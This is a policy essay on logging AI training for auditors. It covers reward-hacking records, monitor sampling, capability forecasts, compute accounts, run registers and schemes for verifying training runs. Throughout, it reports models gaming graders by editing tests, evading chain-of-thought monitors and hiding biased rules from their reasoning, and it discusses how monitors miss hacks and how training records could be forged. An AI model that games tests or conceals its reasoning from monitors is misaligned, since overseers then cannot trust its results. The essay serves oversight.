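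Auditors need a record of grader changes mainly to interpret the other logged data. When OpenAI's engineers closed the loophole that let the model exit early, episodes that relied on it stopped earning the reward. Without a record of the fix, an auditor could mistake the resulting fall in reward for a failure in training.

The exposure record should also name any earlier model whose reasoning went into the training data and link to that model's exposure record. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, and a model trained this way could pick up misleading habits of reasoning even if no grader ever read its own chain of thought.

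Most of these records do well on the five-part test. They are directly relevant to risk, and the reward series, change log and exposure record cost little to keep. Monitoring is expensive, but a developer can limit the cost by checking a sample of episodes. The list of environments is more sensitive, because it would show competitors what a developer is training its models to do. Using code numbers and broad categories, such as "coding" or "office work", would hide most of this and keep the curves usable. Exposure records are probably the least durable, since they would lose their purpose if models stopped reasoning in readable text.

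### Measuring the gap without a gold standard

The biggest difficulty is that many tasks have no gold measure. Developers can check a program with a hidden test, but no test shows as clearly whether a business plan is good or a summary is fair. For such tasks they must rely on the judgment of people or another model, and both can be fooled. Gao and colleagues note that human judges sometimes choose answers that only appear to meet their wishes, a problem the experiment did not capture. *ImpossibleBench* avoids this difficulty because its tasks, unlike ordinary training tasks, have no honest solution.

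Gaps are also not comparable between developers. Developers may score answers on different scales, such as 0 to 1 or ten points. One may train mostly on short puzzles and another on large repositories, where GPT-5 cheated far more. A developer with a weak monitor will also report fewer exploits than one with a strong monitor, so if a regulator published a ranking by exploit rate, the most careful developers could easily rank worst.

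A reasonable reply is to compare each developer with its own earlier runs and to keep a sample of episodes that outsiders can grade. This comparison removes many of the differences in scales and tasks, but a developer's own measurements also change. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that readers should generally not compare its results with scores from previous cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. Within three weeks of publishing the card, OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations and added new results for Astra.

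Developers can correct for much of the effect of changing monitors by running the new monitor on old episodes. Suppose last year's monitor flagged 2.0% of last year's sample for cheating, while the new monitor flags 3.0% of that sample and 2.4% of this year's. Measured by the new monitor, the rate fell from 3.0% to 2.4%, though comparing each year's original figure would show a rise from 2.0% to 2.4%. The developer can make this correction only if it has kept the old episodes.

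Even a corrected trend can show improvement while the problem remains serious, as when a developer's exploit rate falls from 40% to 30%. A newer model may also be better at hiding its cheating, so the monitor would flag fewer episodes even though the cheating continued. Outside grading helps most in that case.

Each kept episode should include the full chain of thought, the model's actions, the files it changed, and exactly what the grader received and returned. Without the chain of thought, outside graders would have the same handicap as OpenAI's weaker monitor, which missed 40% of the instances of two very simple hacks. Software should choose the episodes at random, before anyone knows which ones look bad, and should take some from every environment so that a hack confined to a small environment can still be found.

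For coding tasks, an outsider can apply the same mechanical check to any developer's model. In their smaller experiment, Baker and colleagues undid the model's changes to the tests and reran the originals. They counted an episode as cheating if the model's code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This check misses other tricks, such as writing the expected answers directly into the code, but it does not depend on anyone's opinion or on a developer's monitor.

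Open-ended tasks are harder, and reading individual episodes may not be enough. *Do models say what they learn?* describes using reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model biased rules for approving loans, such as accepting every Canadian applicant. The model followed the rules but rarely mentioned nationality or the other deciding attributes in its reasoning. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, so a reviewer would notice the bias only by comparing many applicants.

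The reply therefore works well for code and other tasks where an outsider can rerun a check. For open-ended tasks, outside experts can still judge a small sample, but their verdicts will be slower, more expensive and easier to dispute. A regulator would do better to treat a widening gap on such tasks as a reason to examine additional episodes than to set a maximum gap for every developer.

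## Capability measurements taken during training

Even without reward hacking, a model can become dangerous during training by getting very good at something harmful, such as breaking into computer systems. Developers test intermediate checkpoints partly to notice this before training ends. But an outsider can learn little from a score alone. Suppose one checkpoint completes 23% of a set of hacking tasks and the next completes 41%. Scores are supposed to rise during training, so the increase is alarming only if it is much larger than the developer expected. The best evidence of that expectation is a forecast the developer recorded before the test.

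Without a forecast, outsiders have to guess whether a model is about as capable as its developer expected or far more capable. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyberattack ability, it called the evidence preliminary and gave no earlier forecast for the model.

### How developers test a checkpoint

Engineers can load a checkpoint onto separate processors and test it while training continues. A model partway through pretraining is bad at following instructions, so they usually put a few solved examples in front of each question. On a multiple-choice test, software checks which option the model gives the highest probability. For maths or code, the model writes an answer and a program checks it.

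Tests for dangerous abilities take more work, because an ability may appear only after elicitation, which means drawing it out with the right prompts, tools or extra training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve AI companies and finds commitments on elicitation in seven. Microsoft's policy, for example, mentions fine-tuning the model on the ability being tested and giving it the tools that help it most.

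Scores also vary by chance. If a model completes a share s of n independent tasks, the standard error is:

√(s(1 − s) / n)

A score of 30% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a five-point rise between two checkpoints could easily be chance. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points.

### From forecast to escalation

A logging duty could require four steps:

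1. Before the run starts, the developer records the score it expects at each trigger point, with an error band and the exact test it will use.
2. At each trigger point, it tests the checkpoint.
3. It records the deviation, which is the score minus the forecast.
4. If the score is above the band, it escalates to fuller testing and a written decision on whether to continue.

This invented example uses a test of 400 hacking tasks. The bands are meant to contain the result 90% of the time and combine sampling error with the developer's own uncertainty, which grows later in the run.

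| Share of planned compute used | Forecast | 90% band | Score | Deviation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12% | 8–16% | 13% | +1 | Log |
| 50% | 20% | 15–25% | 23% | +3 | Log |
| 75% | 27% | 21–33% | 41% | +14 | Escalate |

After an escalation, the developer should first rule out a mistake. A sudden rise may be temporary, like the drop in one K2-Horizon model's scores, or test questions may have leaked into the training data. If the result is confirmed, the developer should test related abilities, decide whether its safeguards are still adequate, and issue a new forecast for the rest of the run. It must also keep the original forecast in the record, because the deviation can't be measured without it.

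Developers also need to limit the number of scores that can trigger an escalation. A developer tracking 40 scores at five trigger points would have 200 results, and even with perfectly calibrated 90% bands, about ten would land above the band by chance. With 99% bands, about one would. A few carefully chosen tests with wide bands would probably be more useful than dozens with narrow ones.

### Jumps that come from the metric

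The choice of metric can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent. The chance of an exact match, in which every token is right, is p³⁰. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.97, the exact-match score rises from about 4% to 40%. With a five-token answer, the same improvement looks much less dramatic:

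| Accuracy per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 44% | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 21% |
| 0.97 | 86% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 74% |

This arithmetic is central to a dispute over "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better.

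Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens instead of by exact match, the improvement was smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Multiple-choice grading can also turn a tiny improvement into a jump in score. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% and a wrong one 41% scores zero on that question, but it gets full marks once the right option becomes slightly more likely than the wrong one.

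Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They noted that the loss on some tasks improved steadily while the scores stayed near chance, but thought partial credit could not explain everything, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues have the better explanation for many of the published jumps, but that doesn't make a jump harmless. If a cyberattack requires 30 correct commands in a row, a model whose success rate rises from 4% to 40% has become far more dangerous, even if its accuracy on each command improved smoothly.

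A developer should therefore log both a smooth measure, which is easier to forecast, and the pass rate, which is closer to the danger. It can also use the uncertainty in the smooth measure's forecast to calculate a range for the pass rate. For example, a forecast per-token accuracy of 0.97, give or take 0.01, implies an exact-match score between 29% and 55%. A developer that recorded "40%, plus or minus 2" would be claiming far more precision than that forecast supports.

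### How well can developers predict?

Results since the dispute are mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably only 39% of the time, and that small changes to the experimental setup could change the trend entirely. Loss is usually easier to extrapolate, which is one reason Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to share it. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and informing safety standards.

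Even loss can depart from its trend, though. Alongside that proposal, OpenAI published the log-perplexity (that is, loss) of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026. Extrapolating the old trend for nine months from the break would have predicted a fall of about 0.017, whereas the new line gives 0.117.

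This looks like the kind of deviation that mandatory logging should catch, but the curve was fitted after the fact, and the position of the break depended on the data. A forecast from January 2026 with an error band would have been stronger evidence. The figures also come from only one kind of text. If OpenAI's newer models trained on more code, their loss on code could fall faster than their other abilities improved.

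Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Pachocki proposes limits that developers would agree not to cross until they are better at monitoring their models. Models would take about 11 months to cross that range at the old rate of improvement, but less than seven weeks at the new rate. If a developer tested only every six months, its models could therefore cross the whole range between tests.

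Loss per token depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, so it isn't directly comparable between developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, a developer that splits it into 100 tokens reports 1.00 per token and one that splits it into 130 reports 0.77. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead, as Magic does, removes this difference, as long as both developers use the same passage.

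The bigger problem is that models improve after pretraining. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) examines open-weight reasoning models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed developers. If it does, a forecast based only on pretraining loss would miss about half the progress, so developers also need to forecast and test specific abilities.

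### Trigger points in the EU Code

Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice commits signatories to "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at appropriate trigger points throughout a model's life. Signatories can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much compute it uses to answer, or what tools it can use. Depending on the results, they may have to broaden the assessment or carry out a full one. They must carry out a full assessment before the model reaches the market.

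Measure 1.1 of the Code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate goes into the safety framework, which must also describe and justify the trigger points. Developers send the unredacted framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

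But an estimated date for reaching a risk tier is a poor way to check a single run against expectations. A developer might estimate that it will reach the next tier between March and September 2027, and a checkpoint that doubled its score in December 2026 would not contradict that estimate. The Code does not require developers to record an expected score at each trigger point or how far the actual score differs from it. Adding these requirements would take little extra work, since signatories already have to run the tests.

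### What developers have committed to

Several developers used to tie their evaluations to fixed increases in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra processing. A new method that needs half the compute for the same result doubles the effective compute. Most have since loosened or replaced these intervals.

| Developer | Earlier interval | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
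| Anthropic | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months | Fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements (version 2.2, 2025); policy rewritten in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | More than a twofold increase in effective compute | Before deployment, and at a chosen checkpoint during development if forecasts justify it |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | At various moments, such as the end of a pretraining or post-training run (version 3.0) |
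| Meta | A first checkpoint | Throughout development, against expectations based on comparable models |

Anthropic's experience shows that fixed evaluation intervals are hard to apply. A commenter on *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* asked whether the three-month limit applied during training or only afterwards, which the policy had left unclear. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public history of the policy that it once finished its evaluations three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Version 3.0 of the policy (February 2026) introduced Risk Reports covering all the company's deployed models.

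The compute intervals could also leave long gaps between tests. Suppose a developer last tested a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and then trains a successor with 4 × 10²⁶, using the same algorithms. A fourfold rule would require a test only at the end of the run. A twofold rule would add one test halfway through.

Compute triggers can also miss improvements made between major training runs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, made one team responsible for forecasting risks and called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Two years later, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it planned to run automated tests more frequently.

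The newer commitments leave more to OpenAI's judgement. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. This can work only if OpenAI tests the model during development. Yet the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, commits the company only to an assessment process that "may take place" at that stage, though it sets performance levels in advance for the tests before deployment. The Preparedness Framework also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. Outsiders can check whether an increase was unexpected only if OpenAI recorded what it expected.

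In practice OpenAI has gone further than these documents. While its largest planned run was on hold in August, it trained and tested models at smaller scale to gather evidence before going ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organizes safeguards around the stages of research, internal deployment and release. A trigger at the start of each stage is easy for an outsider to verify, but it won't catch an ability that appears partway through.

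Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* comes closest to the procedure set out above. For each frontier model, Meta describes the abilities it expects and picks a "reference class" of comparable models. It then monitors performance against those expectations throughout development and uses the results to trigger further tests. Meta also promises expedited updates to its internal-use risk report if capabilities rise at an unprecedented rate. However, it does not promise a dated forecast with an error band, so it could revise the reference class after a surprising result without outsiders knowing that the result had been surprising.

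Some companies set simple testing schedules. When METR compared the policies in December 2025, Naver planned to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold, and Microsoft planned an initial assessment at least every six months. A fixed schedule is crude, but it still prompts testing when a company improves its models without using much more compute.

### Making the forecast a condition of training

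*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes giving capability forecasts legal force through a process adapted from the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would need authorization before starting. Its application would include a timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress, and proof of the agreed safety and security measures. Tests of checkpoints during the run would show how predictable and manageable the training was. If the model's capabilities far exceeded the forecast, the regulator could pause the run.

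The proposal goes well beyond Belfield's list, which includes an expected capability level only as information to share. Its main attraction is that it would give the regulator a reason to act before a dangerous model is finished. The proposal relies on the idea that abilities can appear unpredictably, which the dispute over metrics weakens somewhat. But the argument for checking progress against a forecast holds even if most apparent jumps turn out to reflect smooth improvement.

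But a pause is expensive. At $2 per GPU-hour, leaving 100,000 processors idle would waste $4.8 million a day, though the developer could use some of them for other work. Developers would be tempted to forecast very high scores with very wide bands, so that no result could exceed them. The regulator could counter this by requiring the safeguards that a model at the top of the band would need. For example, a developer that forecast expert-level hacking ability would have to protect the model's weights as securely as a model with that ability would require, before training began. Wide bands could also mean more trigger points, since a developer that can't predict its model's progress has more reason to check on it.

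It is too early to pause a run automatically whenever a score leaves the band. Anthropic said in 2024 that its techniques could not make confident predictions across the sixfold safety buffer in its earlier policy, so it relied on rough ones. A deviation should start a review with a short deadline, and the regulator should order a pause only if the review finds a danger that the safeguards don't cover or the developer fails to complete the review.

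### What early tests miss

Tests of early checkpoints underestimate what the finished model will be able to do. The learning rate is still high during pretraining, which lowers scores, and the model has not yet had the later training that helps it apply what it has learned. Reinforcement learning alone raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's instruction-following score by more than 12 points. Similarly, OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's capabilities because better tools and prompts keep appearing.

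A developer can correct for part of this by fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint before testing it, or by using results from earlier models. If the last model scored 20% on a test at the end of pretraining and 35% after all later training, the developer should probably expect a new checkpoint at 25% to reach 40% or more. The log should include both the measured score and the adjusted one.

Testing also takes time and skilled people. Some of Anthropic's 2024 evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering, although the company thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low. Automated tests can run at every trigger point, but expert attempts to draw out dangerous abilities may take weeks, and the checkpoint could be out of date by then. According to Meta, one way developers could lose control of AI is if capabilities emerge faster than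 a company can evaluate them. It makes sense to run automated tests often and reserve expert testing for deviations and the end of each major stage.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested than they do in real use.

### Results to log when nothing crosses a threshold

A developer that logs only crossed thresholds will have almost nothing to show an investigator until a model has already crossed one. Recording only that a threshold was "not crossed" can also hide how close the model came. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Someone reviewing that decision would need the scores behind it.

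For every planned evaluation, the developer should therefore log:

- the original forecast and band, with the date and any later revisions
- the result on each task, along with the overall score
- a smooth measure, such as the probability the model gave to the right answer
- the checkpoint, prompts, tools, number of attempts and any fine-tuning used
- any escalation, what the review found and who decided to continue
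- tests that the developer skipped, delayed or abandoned, with the reason

An auditor who has the results for each task can recalculate the score under a different metric. Schaeffer and colleagues did this to show that some apparent jumps in capability were gradual improvements. The auditor also needs the test conditions, because a model given ten attempts per task will usually score higher than one given a single attempt. The log should include unusually low scores too, since they may come from a training bug or a badly run test.

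These records do well on most of the five-part test. They bear directly on risk and take up little space, and an outsider with the saved checkpoint can repeat the capability tests. The questions and answers are more sensitive than the scores, because a detailed record of testing a model's biological weapons capabilities could help an attacker. The developer can keep the questions and answers under tighter security and give the regulator the scores.

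The records also become more useful with each run, because an auditor can compare more of the developer's forecasts with actual results. About 90 of every 100 results should fall inside the 90% forecast bands. If only 60 do, the developer understands its training less well than it thinks. If all 100 do, the bands are probably too wide to help anyone spot an unusual result.

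## Compute accounts, run registers and saved checkpoints

Any of the records described so far could be false or incomplete. A developer could hand over a clean loss curve from a different run, or accurate forecasts for three models and nothing about a fourth. Compute accounts help auditors detect this. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves evidence in job schedulers, cloud bills and electricity meters that is hard to falsify consistently. Auditors can use a run register to see which logs ought to exist, and saved checkpoints to measure the model again and compare the results with the logs.

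### Two estimates of the same run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradient takes about twice as much work, or four more operations, which makes about six operations per parameter per token.

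The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is the utilization, the share of that peak the chips achieve on average.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula yields 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in line with the paper's own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For the hardware estimate, Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 processors. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format Meta used, and Meta's engineers achieved about 400 trillion in their main configuration, a utilization of about 40%. Multiplying these out gives:

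3.084 × 10⁷ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4.0 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware estimate is 17% higher, probably mostly because of lost time. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days and reported that useful training took just over 90% of elapsed time. If the GPU-hours include the other 10%, the hardware estimate falls to about 4.0 × 10²⁵. Meta also trained on about 800 billion tokens of long documents, which would add 0.19 × 10²⁵ to the first estimate if the 15.6 trillion excludes them. The simple formula also omits some of the computation that relates tokens to each other. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, NVIDIA counts about 9% more operations than the formula does. After the correction for lost time, either addition would bring the two estimates within a few per cent of each other.

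A larger mismatch would need explaining. If Meta had declared the same GPU-hours but only 5 trillion tokens, the implied utilization would be 11%. An auditor would ask whether the chips had sat idle, whether engineers had discarded a lot of training, or whether the chips had trained something else. If Meta had declared all the tokens but only 10 million GPU-hours, each chip would have had to run at 106% of its peak. That would mean Meta had used more GPU-hours than it declared, had reported the wrong token count, or had trained in an 8-bit format, for which the H100's peak is twice as high.

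The auditor also needs to know how the developer defined each number. For Google's PaLM, *MLSYSIM* (2026) gives a hardware utilization of 57.8% but a model utilization of 46.2%. The higher figure includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, so using it would inflate the compute estimate by a quarter.

Counting compute for mixture-of-experts models takes even more care, because each token uses only some of the parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) therefore counts only the active ones. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Counting active parameters gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. Counting all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, well above it.

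Even careful compute estimates can't rule out a hidden run. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. On a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train another model above the threshold. To find missing runs, an auditor should compare chip-hours, which schedulers can count far more precisely than anyone can estimate FLOP.

### Which compute counts?

Developers in the EU already need some kind of compute account. According to the Commission's guidelines, they should estimate a model's total compute before the large pretraining run begins and keep tracking it afterwards. If they expect the total to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining their method.

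The compute total depends heavily on what the developer includes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting nearly everything a developer spends on building a model, because developers could hide compute in any exempt activity. The Commission's list of what to count is narrower.

| Activity | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
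|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Count | Count |
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Exclude if people only learned from them | Count |
| Training a teacher model whose outputs train the new model | Exclude | Count, unless someone else released it openly |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Exclude | Count |
| Work done only to reduce risks to society | Exclude evaluations and adversarial testing | Exclude, with a justification that auditors can check |

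A model's compute total can depend heavily on how teacher models are counted. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP training a large model, then trains a smaller one on a trillion tokens of its output. If the large model has 400 billion parameters, generating those tokens takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The Commission would count the compute used to generate the tokens but not the compute used to train the large model. If the developer had instead started the new model from the large model's weights, all 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count. Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as a real example of the problem. Its developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, which excluded the cost of training its teacher model.

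Counting everything also has drawbacks, because basic research may contribute to several models and there is no obviously right way to divide it among them. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear and want developers to file itemized reports that justify each estimate and exemption. For a logging requirement, itemizing matters more than choosing the perfect total. If the developer lists teacher models and discarded branches separately, a regulator can calculate the total under either set of rules and recalculate old totals when the rules change.

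### What is one run?

A register of runs needs a definition of a run, and the obvious definitions are too narrow or too broad. If every uninterrupted job counted as a run, 54 days of Llama 3 training would have produced more than 460 register entries. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. This makes sense for deciding who is responsible for the model, but in a register with one entry per lifecycle, a single entry could cover years of updates.

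Registering only pretraining runs would be simpler, but it would miss much of what makes recent models better, as Ivanov's comparison of open-weight models suggested. Reinforcement learning also makes the accounting harder, because the model uses compute to write answers that it may never train on. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of answers and the training program discards half of them, writing the answers takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP and training on the rest takes about 3 × 10²³. A developer that applied the usual formula only to the tokens used in training would miss 40% of the total. Writing answers also tends to use chips less efficiently than training does, so the developer should record its utilization separately.

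A workable legal definition might be: a training run is a connected series of weight updates that starts from random weights or a named checkpoint, follows one declared plan, and ends when the developer stops it or changes its purpose. Under this definition:

- Automatic restarts and rollbacks stay within the run, as branches of it.
- A new stage, such as the move from pretraining to reinforcement learning, starts a new run.
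- A model in continual training gets a new entry every three months, or sooner if it uses a set amount of compute.
- Generating data or answers for a run counts as part of that run, even on other chips.

Developers could still divide a big run into small ones, but they would gain little if legal thresholds applied to the total compute of a model's lineage, meaning all the runs and checkpoints it descends from. The lineage has to allow for more than one parent. For example, Olmo 3's engineers merged two mid-training runs. Both runs belong in the merged model's total, but the pretraining they share should count only once.

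### The run register

The developer should enter each run in the register before it starts. If entries came only at the end, a developer could leave out a run that went badly. Each entry needs:

- the start date, purpose and person who approved the run
- the starting checkpoint, with its fingerprint, and any teacher models
- the planned and actual tokens and chip-hours
- the clusters used, including rented ones
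- the end date, the final checkpoint's fingerprint and the outcome, with a reason if the developer abandoned the run

The minimum size could be 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's rough guide for what counts as a general-purpose model. One monthly total for all smaller experiments would be enough.

This invented register shows why abandoned runs belong in it:

| Run | Started from | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Outcome |
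|---|---|---|---|
| A, pretraining | Random weights | 4.0 | Abandoned because of a data bug |
| B, pretraining | Random weights | 7.0 | Completed |
| C, mid-training | B | 0.5 | Completed |
| D, reinforcement learning | C | 1.5 | Released |

The training runs in the released model's lineage used 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, just below the EU threshold. Including run A brings the project's total to 1.3 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The Commission's rules would probably exclude run A if the engineers took only lessons from it, while Casper and colleagues would include it. Without the register, a regulator wouldn't know to ask whether run A counts. Run A may also have produced a capable model that is still stored on the developer's servers.

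An auditor can check that the register is complete by comparing it with everything the hardware did. A developer with 20,000 GPUs has 43.2 million GPU-hours available in 90 days. Suppose registered runs used 25 million, serving customers used 9 million, small experiments used 4 million, and repairs and idle time took up 2 million. That leaves 3.2 million GPU-hours unexplained. At Llama 3's speed, those hours could supply about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than run A used. The explanation may be harmless, such as a badly labelled job, but the developer should be able to find it.

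### Shavit's scheme for verifying training

A register and a compute account can agree with each other and still describe the wrong training. A developer might declare a run on ordinary web text, for instance, but actually train the model to write malicious code. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check what the chips had really been doing, even if the developer is a hostile government. It works like this:

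1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash of the copy, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, or sends the hash to a server the inspector trusts.
2. For every run, the developer keeps a training transcript, containing the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and regular checkpoints. It gives the inspector hashes of these.
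3. The inspector picks chips at random from a directory of who owns which chips, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
5. On a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, they rerun randomly chosen segments of the training and compare the results with the checkpoints.
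6. If the transcript holds up, programs on the same cluster check whether the run obeyed the rules, such as a limit on compute or a ban on certain data.

The inspector never has to see the data or weights directly, and needs to inspect only a few chips if the run is large. Shavit estimates that an illegal run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over a year, would occupy about 4% of the chips of a developer that has 100,000. With one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding an incriminating hash from the past month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of revealing the run, and inspecting 60 chips a year gives a 90% chance of detecting it. A run the size of GPT-3, about 400 times smaller, would require more than 24,000 inspections a year.

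The snapshots could slow training down, because chips working on the same model have to wait for each other. If each chip took one snapshot every ten days, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would take one about every 53 seconds. Shavit's scheme also depends on security features that many chips in use in 2023 lacked. Step 5 is the hardest part, because it requires a reliable way to tell a true transcript from a false one.

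### Can an auditor replay the training?

The idea of rerunning segments comes from proof-of-learning, a method published in 2021 to help developers prove they had trained a model that someone else claimed to own. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next, and counts the result as a match if its weights are close enough to the recorded ones.

Some difference is unavoidable, because chips round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can vary. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. If the chip does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Thousands of processors combining gradients in slightly different orders will produce slightly different weights, and the differences grow from step to step. Hardware also occasionally returns wrong results without reporting an error,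 which is called silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to it. The verifier therefore has to allow some tolerance, but a larger tolerance makes cheating easier.

Researchers later showed that people could forge evidence that passed the original proof-of-learning checks. Shavit's problem is harder still, since a dishonest developer knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more compute on a forgery than on the training itself. Shavit suggests several defences:

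- The developer submits a hash of its settings and data order before training, so that it can't choose them afterwards to fit the result.
- The initial weights come from a known random procedure, so that the developer can't pass off a partly trained model as a fresh start.
- Verifiers keep some of their tests secret.

These defences make forgery harder, but there is no proof that they prevent it. Committing to the data in advance doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training. A developer could instead commit to the prompts and graders beforehand, then hash the answers as the model produces them.

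Proof-of-training-data checks whether the declared data produced a checkpoint. A model usually predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it was not trained on. A verifier can therefore test the declaration without repeating the training, by comparing the checkpoint's loss on the declared data with its loss on other text. This method is better at showing that the declared data was used than at finding a small amount of undeclared data, which may barely affect the loss on the declared data.

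An auditor can do a simpler but more limited check by loading the checkpoint saved just before a training step, running that step's batch through it and comparing the loss with the log. The losses should match because each step begins by computing the loss on its batch. For a batch of 16 million tokens, this would take about 9 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, or $18 at $2 per GPU-hour, and would expose a loss curve copied from another run. The auditor can also repeat a capability test on a saved checkpoint or have a grader rescore stored answers.

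Rerunning training takes more compute but tests more of the record. If a developer divided Llama 3.1 405B's training into 10,000 segments and falsified 5% of them, rerunning 60 random segments would have a 95% chance of including a false one. This would take about 185,000 GPU-hours, or $370,000. If the developer had falsified only one segment, the chance would be 0.6%. Auditors should therefore choose some segments themselves instead of picking them all at random, especially around rollbacks and changes of data. Shorter segments take less compute to rerun and leave less time for rounding differences to grow, but the developer has to store more checkpoints.

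### Making later changes visible

Auditors also need to know that nobody has edited the logs since the training took place. A hash chain is a simple way to make edits detectable. The logging software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash:

hₙ = hash(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Suppose entry 500 records that engineers switched off a safety monitor. If someone later changes the entry to say the monitor stayed on, the hash of entry 500 and every hash after it will no longer match.

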